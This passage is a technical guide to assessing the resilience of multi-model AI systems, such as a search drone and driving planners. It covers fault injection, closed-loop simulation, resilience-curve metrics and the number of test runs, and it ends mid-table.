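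In a demonstration with 30 programming tasks, each run five times per condition, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second. This added an average of 1.3 seconds to the running time of a simple two-agent system and 59.2 seconds to that of ChatDev, a larger team of software-writing agents. ChatDev's median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for much of its average. The delay didn't change the message's text, so some of the extra time may be normal variation between runs under the same conditions. Comparing two sets of normal runs would measure that variation.

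Finally, the tester removes the fault, watches the system recover and restores everything to its starting state before the next run. The reset is necessary because a strip that the drone wrongly marked as finished stays in its record after the fault is removed. In a live system, a fault can also spread beyond the test. In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, Owotogbe (2025) plans to contain injected failures in isolated environments, with monitoring and a way to recover quickly.

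### Fog and late terrain labels

Suppose the drone's assessor wants to know whether late terrain labels lead to unsafe drop proposals in fog. The camera looks ahead, and the planner needs a label for each piece of ground by the time the drone reaches it. In clear air, the classifier labels ground 400 metres ahead, which the drone reaches in 40 seconds at 10 metres a second. In fog, it can label only the next 60 metres, and the drone slows to 4 metres a second, which leaves 15 seconds. The assessor delays every label by 20 seconds. These numbers are illustrations:

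| Condition | Time until the drone arrives | Delay | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 40 seconds | None | 40 seconds |
| Clear air, late labels | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Fog | 15 seconds | None | 15 seconds |
| Fog, late labels | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds too late |

The label still arrives with time to spare under either disruption alone, but the two together delay it until after the drone has arrived. The planner then keeps the old label, as described in its interface record. If that label came from a survey in a dry summer and the ground is now a bog, the drone may propose dropping supplies into the bog.

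The assessor runs all four conditions in simulation over the same ground, with the same wind and the same people to find. The code that delays the labels stays in place in all four, with the delay set to zero in the conditions that don't need one. Slowing down the drone's computer would be a poor substitute because it would slow all three models. The fog has to be part of the simulated scene so that it affects the detector as well as the classifier.

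To confirm that the disruptions took place, the assessor checks that each label reached the planner 20 seconds after leaving the classifier, and that visibility in the images fell as intended. For every proposed drop site, the assessor logs which label the planner used, when the camera took the corresponding image, and whether the ground was actually safe. The labels have no timestamps, and adding them would change the interface under test, so the assessor keeps the times in a separate log.

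The assessor then ends the delay while the fog continues, and later clears the fog. After each change, the assessor records how long the planner takes to return to current labels. The test code must release the delayed labels in their original order, because otherwise an old label could overwrite a newer one and the test would have created the fault. Before the next run, the assessor resets the terrain map, the record of finished strips and the battery.

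If unsafe proposals based on old labels appear only when both disruptions are present, the assessor has found a way for the drone to fail. How often this failure would happen in service depends on how often fog coincides with delays of more than 15 seconds. Fog may make such delays more likely, because the classifier could take longer to process foggy images.

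## Running the whole system in simulation, replay and the field

The test with fog and late terrain labels needs a setting in which the drone's route can change what its camera sees. A closed-loop test has this property: the system's actions change what it senses next. Assessors can choose among four settings, only some of which close the loop:

| Setting | Interactions it preserves | Cost | What it can safely test | What it misses |
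|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Messages between models, with real sensor data | Minutes of computing | Any fault, because nothing moves | Effects of the system's actions on its later inputs |
| Closed-loop simulation | Feedback through the route and the surroundings | Hours or days of computing, plus building the simulator | Crashes, rare weather, combined faults | Whatever the simulator omits or gets wrong |
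| Hardware or staging test | Real timing, computer load and connecting software | Equipment and staff | Frozen sensors, lost messages, overload | Real surroundings and real users |
| Limited field trial | Every interaction that happens to occur, including those with people | Crews, permits and weeks of work | Mild disruptions, with a safety pilot | Rare events, dangerous faults, exact repeats |

A hardware test might connect the drone's actual computer to a simulated flight. The equivalent for an online service is a staging copy, which duplicates the service but has no real users.

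Replay is much faster than simulation, and road tests are the slowest. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring an object detector took about four minutes on recorded data, while testing it in simulated driving took three days. Pan and colleagues note that collecting data on rare failures could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Teams therefore tend to use replay to reject bad versions quickly, simulation to test most disruptions, and field tests to check the simulator.

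### A wrong turn in replay

Suppose the drone once flew past a boulder and, 20 seconds later, over an injured walker. The team replays the recorded images through a new version of the three models. The new detector marks the boulder as a person, and the planner orders a left turn to inspect it. The next images still come from the old route, so the walker appears 20 seconds later and the detector finds her. The log shows one false alarm and no missed people.

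In a closed-loop test, the drone turns left and the walker never comes into view. If the planner also marks her strip as finished, the drone will not return. This failure would not count against the drone's limit on missed people, because that limit covers only people who come into view. It would show up in the share of the area searched, if the team measures that share from the flight path. Replaying more recordings would not help, because they contain only images from routes already flown.

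Some driving tests close part of the loop, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares several of them. In the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the planner plans once from recorded images and the software follows that plan for a few seconds. The second version adds artificial images of where the car might have gone. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator, closes the loop fully, with traffic that reacts to the car.

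Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested a method between replay and full simulation. They updated the car's speed and position after each action but kept the recorded images. A run took 0.9 seconds of computing, compared with 17 seconds when software generated new images. On events where two planners had different outcomes in the full simulation, this method gave the better planner the higher score about 70 per cent of the time, while an ordinary replay score did no better than chance. The method works because a car stays close to its recorded path for a few seconds, so it would fail for the drone's left turn.

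### Real models or statistical stand-ins

In simulation, the assessor can run the real detector on simulated images or replace it with a statistical error model, which takes the true positions of people from the simulator and adds misses and false alarms. The error model needs no images, so it allows many more runs, and its error rates can be measured on real photographs. The real detector is slower and may perform poorly on images that look artificial, but running it can reveal mistakes that nobody has thought to measure.

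An error model with the right average accuracy can still give the wrong answer if it treats persistent misses as independent, as in the five-frame example. Misses can also persist from one pass to the next. Suppose the drone flies every strip twice in fog, and each pass misses 2 per cent of people. An error model that draws a fresh result for each pass predicts that the drone will miss 0.04 per cent of people both times. If the missed people are under trees that hide them on both passes, the second pass finds nobody new and the true figure is still 2 per cent.

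The error rates must also change with the conditions the drone meets, such as fog, low sun and height above the ground. Errors that share a cause must occur together, so the simulator should draw the detector's and classifier's errors jointly. Before relying on an error model, the team should run a sample of missions twice, once with the real models and once with the stand-ins. If the stand-ins produce fewer failures, the team should first check whether the error model omits errors that persist over time or share a cause.

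Pan and colleagues kept the real detectors in their driving simulator and corrupted the data passed between modules, for instance by deleting laser-scan points or adding noise to images. The detectors then made their own mistakes, but those mistakes are only as realistic as the corrupted data.

### Do perception scores predict driving?

Standard accuracy scores count a missed car far behind the vehicle the same as a missed car in front of it. Planner-centred metrics, developed around 2020, instead measure how much a detector's errors change the planner's output. Schreier and colleagues tested whether these metrics were an improvement. They put 16 detectors, one at a time, into the same simulated car and drove 36 routes with each.

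The planner-centred metrics were the weaker predictors of the driving score. The better of the two had a correlation of 0.78 with it, compared with 0.81 for standard accuracy and 0.85 for a score that also covers errors in position, size, heading and speed. The experiment's design favoured high correlations. Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from data logged on the same drives, so each detector was scored on scenes that its own errors had helped to create. A stored test set would not include those scenes. They also used only one planner.

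Whether improving one component helps depends on the rest of the system. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) switched a detector from low to high image resolution and recorded whether the car's next decision improved. Usually the decision did not change. When its score did change, it got worse in 34 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and planner. In one frame, the sharper image revealed a bus that the detector had missed, but the software misjudged the bus's position and braked hard, although the bus was not in the car's path. The study covers single decisions, so it does not show whether a later decision would have corrected the mistake.

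Zhu and colleagues, from Toyota and the University of North Texas, measured longer consequences. They adapted three published detectors to a new car's cameras and passed the detections to two planners for 16 seconds of simulated driving:

| Objects given to the planner | Detection accuracy (0 to 1) | Success with rule-based planner | Success with learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | n/a | 89.7% | 56.8% |
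| Detector A, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector B, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector C, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

Better detection raised the success rate in five of the six comparisons. But the rule-based planner did not do best with the most accurate detector, and the learned planner did better with adapted detector A than with the true objects. Before adaptation, detector A detected almost nothing, yet the rule-based planner using it still succeeded in 71 per cent of events. Many of the events must therefore have required little perception.

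A closed-loop test can also isolate the planner's contribution by changing only the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) examines 182 runs in which the learned planner of UniAD, a well-known driving model, hit a car. With the same perception, a textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them, so those crashes were avoidable without better perception. The other 151 could be due to either perception or planning, since the textbook planner has weaknesses of its own.

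### Do open-loop planning scores predict driving?

An open-loop planning score rates a plan without testing what happens when the vehicle follows it. The simplest such scores measure how far a plan departs from a human driver's recorded path. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported that such errors correlated poorly with driving quality. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out one reason, which is that these scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human driver overtook.

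NAVSIM's score instead counts collisions, departures from the road and progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. But the planner with the best collision score came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because they also report that the Bench2Drive rules behind these results score slow driving separately. Repeated closed-loop runs of one model can also differ by about 5 points out of 100, and most of the published scores come from single runs. On this evidence, open-loop scores can be used to shortlist planners but not to choose between planners that score similarly.

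The relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results may weaken further when a team compares versions of one planner. *iPad* (2025) reports that, across 20 saved versions of each of two designs, better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. This may be because recorded traffic does not react to the car.

Training a planner to raise its open-loop score can make it drive worse in closed loop. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but closed-loop success fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent and collisions rose from 7.8 to 12.2 per cent of events. The planner tended to start each plan about 0.7 metres a second faster than the car was moving. Speeding up the start of a plan by 1 metre a second changed the open-loop score by less than 0.001. In closed loop, however, the car follows only the first half-second of each plan before making another,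 so it repeats the error every time.

The test used 90 four-second events, half chosen because the original planner had failed on them in open loop. On NAVSIM's public data, the same kind of training slightly improved both scores. The conflict is therefore avoidable, but a team that looks only at the open-loop score cannot tell whether the two scores conflict.

### A wildfire fleet in closed-loop simulation

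Replay would be nearly useless for a firefighting fleet, because each water drop changes where the fire spreads. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) instead uses a simulation from the German Aerospace Center. Every ten minutes, a coordinator trained by trial and error gives each of ten aircraft one of 17 tactics, and the aircraft pick their targets by fixed rules. The experiment shows how strongly a closed-loop result depends on the scenario, although the fleet is not a multi-model system because only the coordinator is a trained model.

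Çetinkaya and colleagues trained three coordinators on 150,000 simulated fires each. One trained on Palisades, based on the California fire of January 2025, one on a harder, hypothetical fire in the Pyrenees, and one on both places at once. The ignition point varied within an area of 4 square kilometres. All three then faced the same 1,000 new fires in each place, and another 1,000 on the Greek island of Salamis, where none had trained. The table gives average effectiveness, which is close to 1 when damage is slight and negative when the fire escapes the region:

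| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed assignment of tactics | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades coordinator contained 98.1 per cent of fires in Palisades but only 6.2 per cent in the Pyrenees, and on Salamis it did worse than random tactics. The Pyrenees coordinator transferred much better. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that most Palisades fires are so easy to contain that training on them seldom rewards a better choice of tactics. They describe the Pyrenees coordinator's small shortfall in Palisades as statistically insignificant, but their paired tests give a p-value of 0.0012, so the shortfall is probably real.

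Changing the ignition point within one region had a similar effect. A coordinator trained on a single ignition point in the Pyrenees scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 when the ignition point varied, a drop that testing only on the training fire would have missed.

Çetinkaya and colleagues point out that they tested robustness across scenarios, not resilience to disruptions during a mission. In their tests, no aircraft failed, no airport closed, and the coordinator always had perfect information. The 98.1 per cent containment rate therefore does not show how the fleet would cope with losing a seaplane during a fire.

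### Checking a simulator against field data

To check a simulator, a team needs field missions that it did not use to build the simulator, including some that went badly. Before comparing simulated and field results, the team should decide how large a difference it will accept in each outcome.

The comparison should then go layer by layer, because errors in two layers can cancel each other out in the final result. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) compares simulation with reality separately for the scene, sensing and control. For the drone, that means comparing the simulated and real terrain and visibility, the detector's misses on simulated and real images of the same place, and the drone's simulated and real responses to the same command in the same wind.

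Zhu and colleagues carried out two checks of this kind. They replayed a human driver's recorded path in the simulator, and it completed all 90 events without a failure. They also gave the planner real images and the simulator's versions of them. The positions it planned for four seconds ahead differed between the two by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop agreed in 99 per cent of frames. These checks make it unlikely that the simulator was causing failures, but they do not show that it reproduces every real failure, particularly as the other road users followed recorded paths and could not react.

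Timing needs its own check. In *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-light control, delay was the most severe difference between simulation and reality. The drone's team should measure the time from image to flight command on the real computer under full load, and put the full range of delays into the simulator.

*Sim2Val* (2025) describes rebuilding events from road tests by replaying the first two seconds and letting the simulator run freely for the next eight, so that the same measures, such as the distance to the nearest road user, can be taken from both the car's log and the simulator. The drone's team could also start from a recorded moment, then compare the area searched, the longest break and the people missed in the simulated and real flights. It should repeat each simulated run, since a slightly different gust can send the drone along another route. If the simulator matches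 the field in clear air but the team has no flights in fog, the simulator's results for fog remain predictions.

### Signs that a test is misleading

A test is a poor measure of perception if a system can score well without its sensors. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with information stored from earlier drives at the same place, which contained nothing about the current traffic. The planner scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with working cameras, but its score fell much further on Bench2Drive.

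Closed-loop testing does not remove the problem, however. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran a program that ignored every sensor and drove towards the next route point at a constant 5 metres a second. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD, another well-known model.

Part of the explanation is that the test software was overriding the model's steering, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off the override, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A drone simulator would have the same flaw if its autopilot silently returned the drone to the planned strip after each of the planner's mistakes.

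They also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Testing a drone that only hovers would expose any similar flaw in a search score.

Rankings can also change from one simulator to another. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared five driving configurations in six closed-loop environments. In 13 of the 15 pairs of environments, the order of at least two configurations differed between the two environments. A team with only one simulator should confirm a narrow difference between two drone designs in field flights before choosing between them.

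## Scoring how performance falls and recovers

The log of a closed-loop run shows the drone's performance at each moment. Let Q(t) be its performance at time t divided by the planned level, so Q is 1 when the drone is on plan and 0 when it has stopped. For a search drone, performance is the new ground it searches per minute. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) calls the same kind of quantity functionality and defines it as the rate at which a system accomplishes its mission. With this measure of performance, the average of Q over a mission equals the share of the planned area searched, so an assessor can compare it with the drone's 75 per cent limit.

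Many engineers call a plot of Q(t) a resilience curve. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) uses "performance curve" instead, because the vertical axis usually shows performance.

### Two runs with the same average

Suppose fog reaches the drone five minutes into each of two 20-minute missions. In run A, the drone slows to 0.4 of its planned rate until minute 9, speeds up steadily to 0.9 by minute 14, and stays there. In run B, it stops completely until minute 9.75 and then resumes at the full rate. These numbers are illustrations:

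| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest drop | 1 − lowest Q(t) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time below a limit q, here 0.8 | Minutes with Q(t) < q | 8 | 4.75 |
| Recovery time, here to 0.9 | Time when Q(t) returns to 0.9 for good − time when the fog arrives | 9 minutes | 4.75 minutes |
| Final level | Q(T), where T is the end of the mission | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average performance | (1 ÷ T) × ∫ Q(t) dt, from 0 to T | 0.7625 | 0.7625 |
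| Longest break | Longest stretch with Q(t) = 0 | None | 4.75 minutes |

Run A's average is based on the equivalent of 15.25 minutes of full-rate searching in 20 minutes: 5 minutes at full rate, the equivalent of 1.6 in the slow stretch, 3.25 during the rise and 5.4 at the end. Run B reaches the same total with 5 minutes before the stop and 10.25 after it.

Both runs therefore pass the area limit. Run B also recovers sooner, ends at a higher level and spends less time below 0.8, but it fails the mission because its break lasts more than three minutes. A buyer comparing averages would rate the runs equal, and one comparing recovery times would prefer the run that failed, so no single score can replace the objective. The drone also has limits on missed people and unsafe drop sites, which the curve doesn't show, so the assessor has to count those separately.

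### From earthquakes to cyber attacks

Bruneau and colleagues proposed the best-known area measure in 2003, for communities hit by earthquakes. As *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) explains, it adds up the lost quality of the infrastructure from the earthquake, at t₀, to full recovery, at t₁:

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

If performance drops suddenly and repairs restore it at a steady pace, the lost performance forms a triangle on a graph of performance over time. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes this "resilience triangle" as the original and widely accepted model, but notes that very few studies have checked the shapes of real curves.

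Run A has no t₁, because the drone never returns to its full rate. If the assessor treats minute 14 as the end of recovery, run A loses 4.15 minutes' worth of searching and looks better than run B, which loses 4.75. If the assessor measures the loss up to minute 20, the two runs lose the same amount.

Researchers in cyber resilience use the area that remains under the curve. Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, divide this area by the starting level multiplied by the length of the mission. For the drone, this gives the average performance. They offer the formula tentatively, along with four checks for any such measure. Repeated measurements should give similar results, similar missions should give similar scores, stronger defences should raise the score, and stronger attacks should lower it. If a measure fails a check, the researcher should find a plausible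 explanation or distrust the method.

One weakness of the area is that it depends on the attack as well as the system. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, point out that the same system scores lower after a longer or more intense attack. They suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's effort instead of time. Fog involves no attacker, so the drone's assessor can compare designs in the same fog instead. Ligo and colleagues also prefer measures of mission accomplishment to technical ones, and cite a military simulation in which an attack halved a system's performance without much effect on the mission.

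The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes another approach, which defines resilience as the probability that the drop in performance and the recovery time both stay within set limits. This is closer to a mission objective than any area-based score, because a fast recovery cannot make up for too large a drop, or vice versa.

### A bonus for improving

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, developed a score for groups of agents that share a resource. For each disruption, it compares a measure of the group's welfare with the same measure in an undisturbed run:

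J = (a + F × b + G × c) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the time before the disruption, b is the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and c is the time from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. F is the area under the disrupted curve during b, divided by the area under the undisturbed curve, and G is the same ratio during c. If the undisturbed level is constant, as in the drone's plan, J is the average performance, so J is 0.7625 for both drone runs.

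When there are two disruptions, the method combines their scores with a bonus for improvement and a penalty for decline, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

combined score = ((J₁ + J₂) ÷ 2) × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

The bonus can reward a bad start, as three invented groups show:

| Group | First disruption | Second disruption | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Improving | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
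| Declining | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The improving group never does better than the steady one, but it gets the higher score. Once J₁ is above 0.5, handling the first disruption even better lowers a group's combined score.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the method in a simulated orchard where apples grow back only on trees that still have some. Some agents had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and others used the language model GPT-4. One to three times per run, the researchers removed each apple with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, always leaving at least one on each tree. They scored the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the agents ate and how hungry they were, then combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight.

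Scores generally fell as the disruptions became larger or more frequent. But at the lowest removal probability, the reinforcement-learning agents scored higher with three disruptions than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, and say that a system "may be rewarded for improving its tolerance to successive disruptions". They could be right, but the combined score does not show whether the agents adapted or just responded poorly to the first disruption. Chance could also explain the result. The curves are averages of only five runs, and with two disruptions the same agents also scored lower at a removal probability of 0.3 than at 0.5, which the bonus does not obviously explain. Publishing J for each disruption would show whether the group had improved.

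The ranking also depended on the type of disruption. The reinforcement-learning agents generally did better when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents did better in all three tests where two greedy bots temporarily joined the orchard.

Each group's score in these tests was relative to its own undisturbed runs, which favours groups that do badly anyway. For example, agents that strip the trees even without a disturbance have little left to lose. For its comparison of GPT-4 agents with people, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) instead used a shared baseline, the median of the four groups' typical curves. People scored higher than the agents, and communication helped the agents more than it helped people. A shared baseline is fairer, but it depends on which groups take part, so adding a fifth would change every score.

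The 2025 paper and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) print F and G as totals over time instead of ratios of areas. This is probably a mistake, because the formula then multiplies by each duration twice. A drone unaffected by fog would score 7.1 instead of 1 if b were 4 minutes and c were 11. An assessor should use the 2024 version of J. Neither later paper includes the bonus. Omitting it suits the 2026 paper, which uses the score to train agents, because the bonus could have taught them to start badly.

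### Attacks that end the run early

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) distinguish robustness from resilience. They tested an AI agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid with 14 connection points. Each of the 35 runs could last up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. The disruptions changed the measurements the agent received, not the grid itself. One program added random errors, another altered every measurement slightly at each step to make the agent's best action look worse, and a third had learned when and how to attack.

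For robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compare the runs with and without the disruption:

lost reward = total reward without the disruption − total reward with it

They also count the steps before the grid fails and the actions that the disruption changed. For resilience, they measure the area between the two reward curves, the time from the start of the disruption to the lowest reward, and the time from there to the highest reward that follows.

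The learned attacker was by far the most harmful. Total reward and survival time both fell below 30 per cent of normal, whereas they stayed above 90 per cent in most of the other tests. Yet some of the resilience measures make this attacker look mild:

| Measure | Random errors, all five rates | Small changes at every step | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 to 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
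| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps from start to lowest reward | 431 to 480 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps for the grid's state to recover | 288 to 339 | 452 | 1,057 |

Early grid failures may explain part of this, because a run that ends early leaves less time for long or repeated drops. The drone's assessor can avoid the problem by continuing to count after a crash and keeping Q at zero until minute 20.

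The area measure also fails one of Kott and Linkov's checks. When the probability of a new random error was 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, the area per 1,000 steps was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 respectively. The number of changed actions rose steadily across the same tests, so the errors were having more effect. The area probably varies too much between runs for 35 runs to rank the five error probabilities reliably.

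### A robot that asks for help

A third approach divides a run into named states. *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2024) studies a robotic arm that sorts coloured objects and learns from a person as it works. If the arm's confidence in an object's class is below 0.4, it prompts the person to sort the object. The performance measure is the share of the last five objects that the arm sorted by itself.

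The steady state begins when this share reaches 1, and the lowest share during that state becomes the threshold for recovery. The disruptive state begins when the share falls to 0. The robot counts as recovered once the share has stayed at or above the threshold for at least as long as the steady state lasted.

In the experiment, the steady state lasted 34 objects and its lowest share was 0.40. The researchers then switched off the lights for the camera above the conveyor belt. The share was below the threshold at 23 of 82 points and above it at the other 59, and the person had to sort 44 of the 82 objects (54 per cent). Switching the lights back on caused a second drop, because the robot had adapted to the dark. A recording that stopped when the fault ended would have missed this second drop.

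The threshold is lenient, since a "recovered" robot may still need help with three objects in five. It also depends on the robot's past performance, so a robot that was erratic before the disruption has a lower standard to meet afterwards. The measure tracks independence rather than accuracy, because a wrongly sorted object counts against the robot only if the person intervenes.

How long the researchers wait before ending the disruption also affects the results. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, counts the period after recovery as part of the disruptive state. If the 82 objects also cover that period, 37 of them came after the robot had recovered. Without those 37, the share above the threshold falls from 72 to 49 per cent (22 of 45). The thesis also expresses recovery time as a fraction of the whole disruptive state, and that fraction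 shrinks the longer the researchers wait.

### How a ranking can change

The two drone runs tie only because the mission lasts 20 minutes. If each drone continued at its final rate, the length of the window would determine which one looked better:

| Window | Average, run A | Average, run B |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | 0.705 | 0.525 |
| First 20 minutes | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| First 30 minutes | 0.808 | 0.842 |

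The interval between points also affects what the curve shows. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals of a tenth of the run for simulated attacks on a computer network, because one total for the whole run hid the recovery and single steps were too noisy to show a pattern. For the drone, a tenth of the run would be two minutes, which is short enough to show the trend but too long for checking breaks. With two-minute averages starting at take-off, run B would be at zero only from minute 6 to minute 8, so its 4.75-minute break could look like a two-minute one.

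Normalisation, or dividing by a reference level, can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a fast drone is meant to search 10 hectares a minute and manages 7 in fog, while a slow one is meant to search 5 and manages 4.5. Divided by their planned rates, the slow drone scores 0.9 and the fast one 0.7, although the fast one searches more ground. Dividing both results by the rate the rescue service needs would rank the fast drone first. Cadet and colleagues divide by the largest possible loss, calculated as if every attack succeeded against the most costly server. Adding a costlier server to the network therefore lowers the score for the same damage.

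The choice of average can change which system scores higher. Suppose one drone scores 1 for searching and 0.2 for delivering supplies, and another scores 0.6 for both. Both have an ordinary average of 0.6. The root-mean-square, which *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) uses to combine objectives, gives 0.72 to the uneven drone and 0.60 to the balanced one. The harmonic mean gives 0.33 to the uneven drone and 0.60 to the balanced one. If a mission needs both functions, the root-mean-square ranks the wrong drone higher.

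### How far an error spreads and who notices

A performance curve shows how much a fault reduced performance but not how the fault spread. Three further measures help show the spread, and the assessor can calculate all of them by comparing the run's logs with those of a matching run without the fault.

Cascade depth is the number of interfaces an error crosses before something stops it. If a boulder is marked as a person and the error passes through the planner and the operator to the ground crew, the depth is three. The assessor should record the deepest cascade as well as the average, because one error that reaches the ground crew may matter more than fifty that stop at the planner.

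The share of requests affected is the number of requests whose result was wrong, late or missing because of the fault, divided by the total number of requests while the fault was present. Time to detect is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm or report that identifies a problem. If nobody notices a problem before the run ends, the assessor should record "not detected within 20 minutes", because leaving such runs out would make detection look faster than it is.

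These two measures should be considered together. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests an hour. A crash that affects every request but triggers an alarm after 12 minutes spoils 200 requests. A silent failure that affects only 5 per cent of requests but lasts 10 hours spoils 500. For the drone, the curve shows a silent failure only if Q(t) is based on the flight path rather than the planner's own record.

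### What to report

The first figure in a report should be mission success, the share of runs that met the objective, with a confidence interval. The assessor should give it separately for each disruption and each limit. If 90 of 100 missions in fog succeed, readers need to know whether the other ten searched too little ground or stopped for too long, because the remedies differ.

*Defining AI Agents* gives formulas for an average success rate across all disruptions and a worst-case rate, which counts a task only if it succeeds under every disruption. Suppose a team flies the same 100 missions under each of four disruptions, and each disruption causes ten failures. The average success rate is 90 per cent. If the same ten missions fail every time, the worst-case rate is also 90 per cent, which suggests that a few missions are difficult. It falls to 60 per cent if ten different missions fail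 under each disruption, which suggests weaknesses spread across many missions. For the drone, the report should also give the longest break and the smallest area searched in any run, with the conditions that produced them.

The report should then show the curves from every run, with the limits and the start and end of each disruption marked. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out that a set of curves shows more about a system's general capacity to cope than a single curve, which records the outcome of one event. A curve of average performance is a poor substitute because it can hide failures. If 20 drones each stopped for 4.75 minutes but at different times, their average might never fall below 0.7, and a reader would see a fleet that slowed down slightly instead of 20 failed missions. Plotting each run as a thin line, with crashed drones at zero until the end, keeps those failures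 visible.

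## Deciding how many runs are enough

If the drone succeeds in 90 of 100 foggy missions, its true success rate could plausibly be from 82 to 95 per cent. This range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which means that ranges calculated this way include the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests. More runs make the interval narrower, but only if each run adds new information.

### What counts as one run

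Two runs are independent if, under the conditions the team has set, the result of one does not help to predict the result of the other. For the drone, one run is a whole mission, started after a full reset, with newly drawn terrain, weather and positions of missing people. Frames from the same mission are not independent, because they show the same people under the same trees. A standard formula estimates how much they are worth:

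effective number of frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per mission and r is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same mission. If 100 missions produce 3,000 frames each and r is 0.5, the 300,000 frames carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

Messages between agents have the same problem, since each one influences the next. If an agent has a memory, whole runs can also depend on one another. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is no longer the same test article a week later, even if nobody has changed the system. The tester should either clear the memory before each run or treat the whole series as one run.

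ReliabilityBench shows how a large number of runs can mislead. Its 480 episodes per model come from only 20 tasks, each with three wordings, two fault levels, two agent designs and two repeats. Gupta concludes from a 2.5-point difference that the simpler agent design is more robust. Even if all 240 episodes per design were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

### Missions, seeds and repeated calls

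Results vary for three main reasons. Some missions are harder than others. Within one mission, the gusts arrive at different times depending on the random seed, a number that fixes the simulator's sequence of chance events. A model may also give different outputs for the same input.

To separate these sources, the team can repeat a mission with the same seed, then with new seeds, and then fly different missions. Suppose the drone succeeds in 80 per cent of missions, so the variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Of this, 0.10 comes from differences between missions, 0.04 from seeds and 0.02 from repeated calls. If every repeat uses a new seed and new calls, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured success rate) depends on how the team spends its runs:

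| Plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 missions, 10 times each | 100 | 10.3 points |
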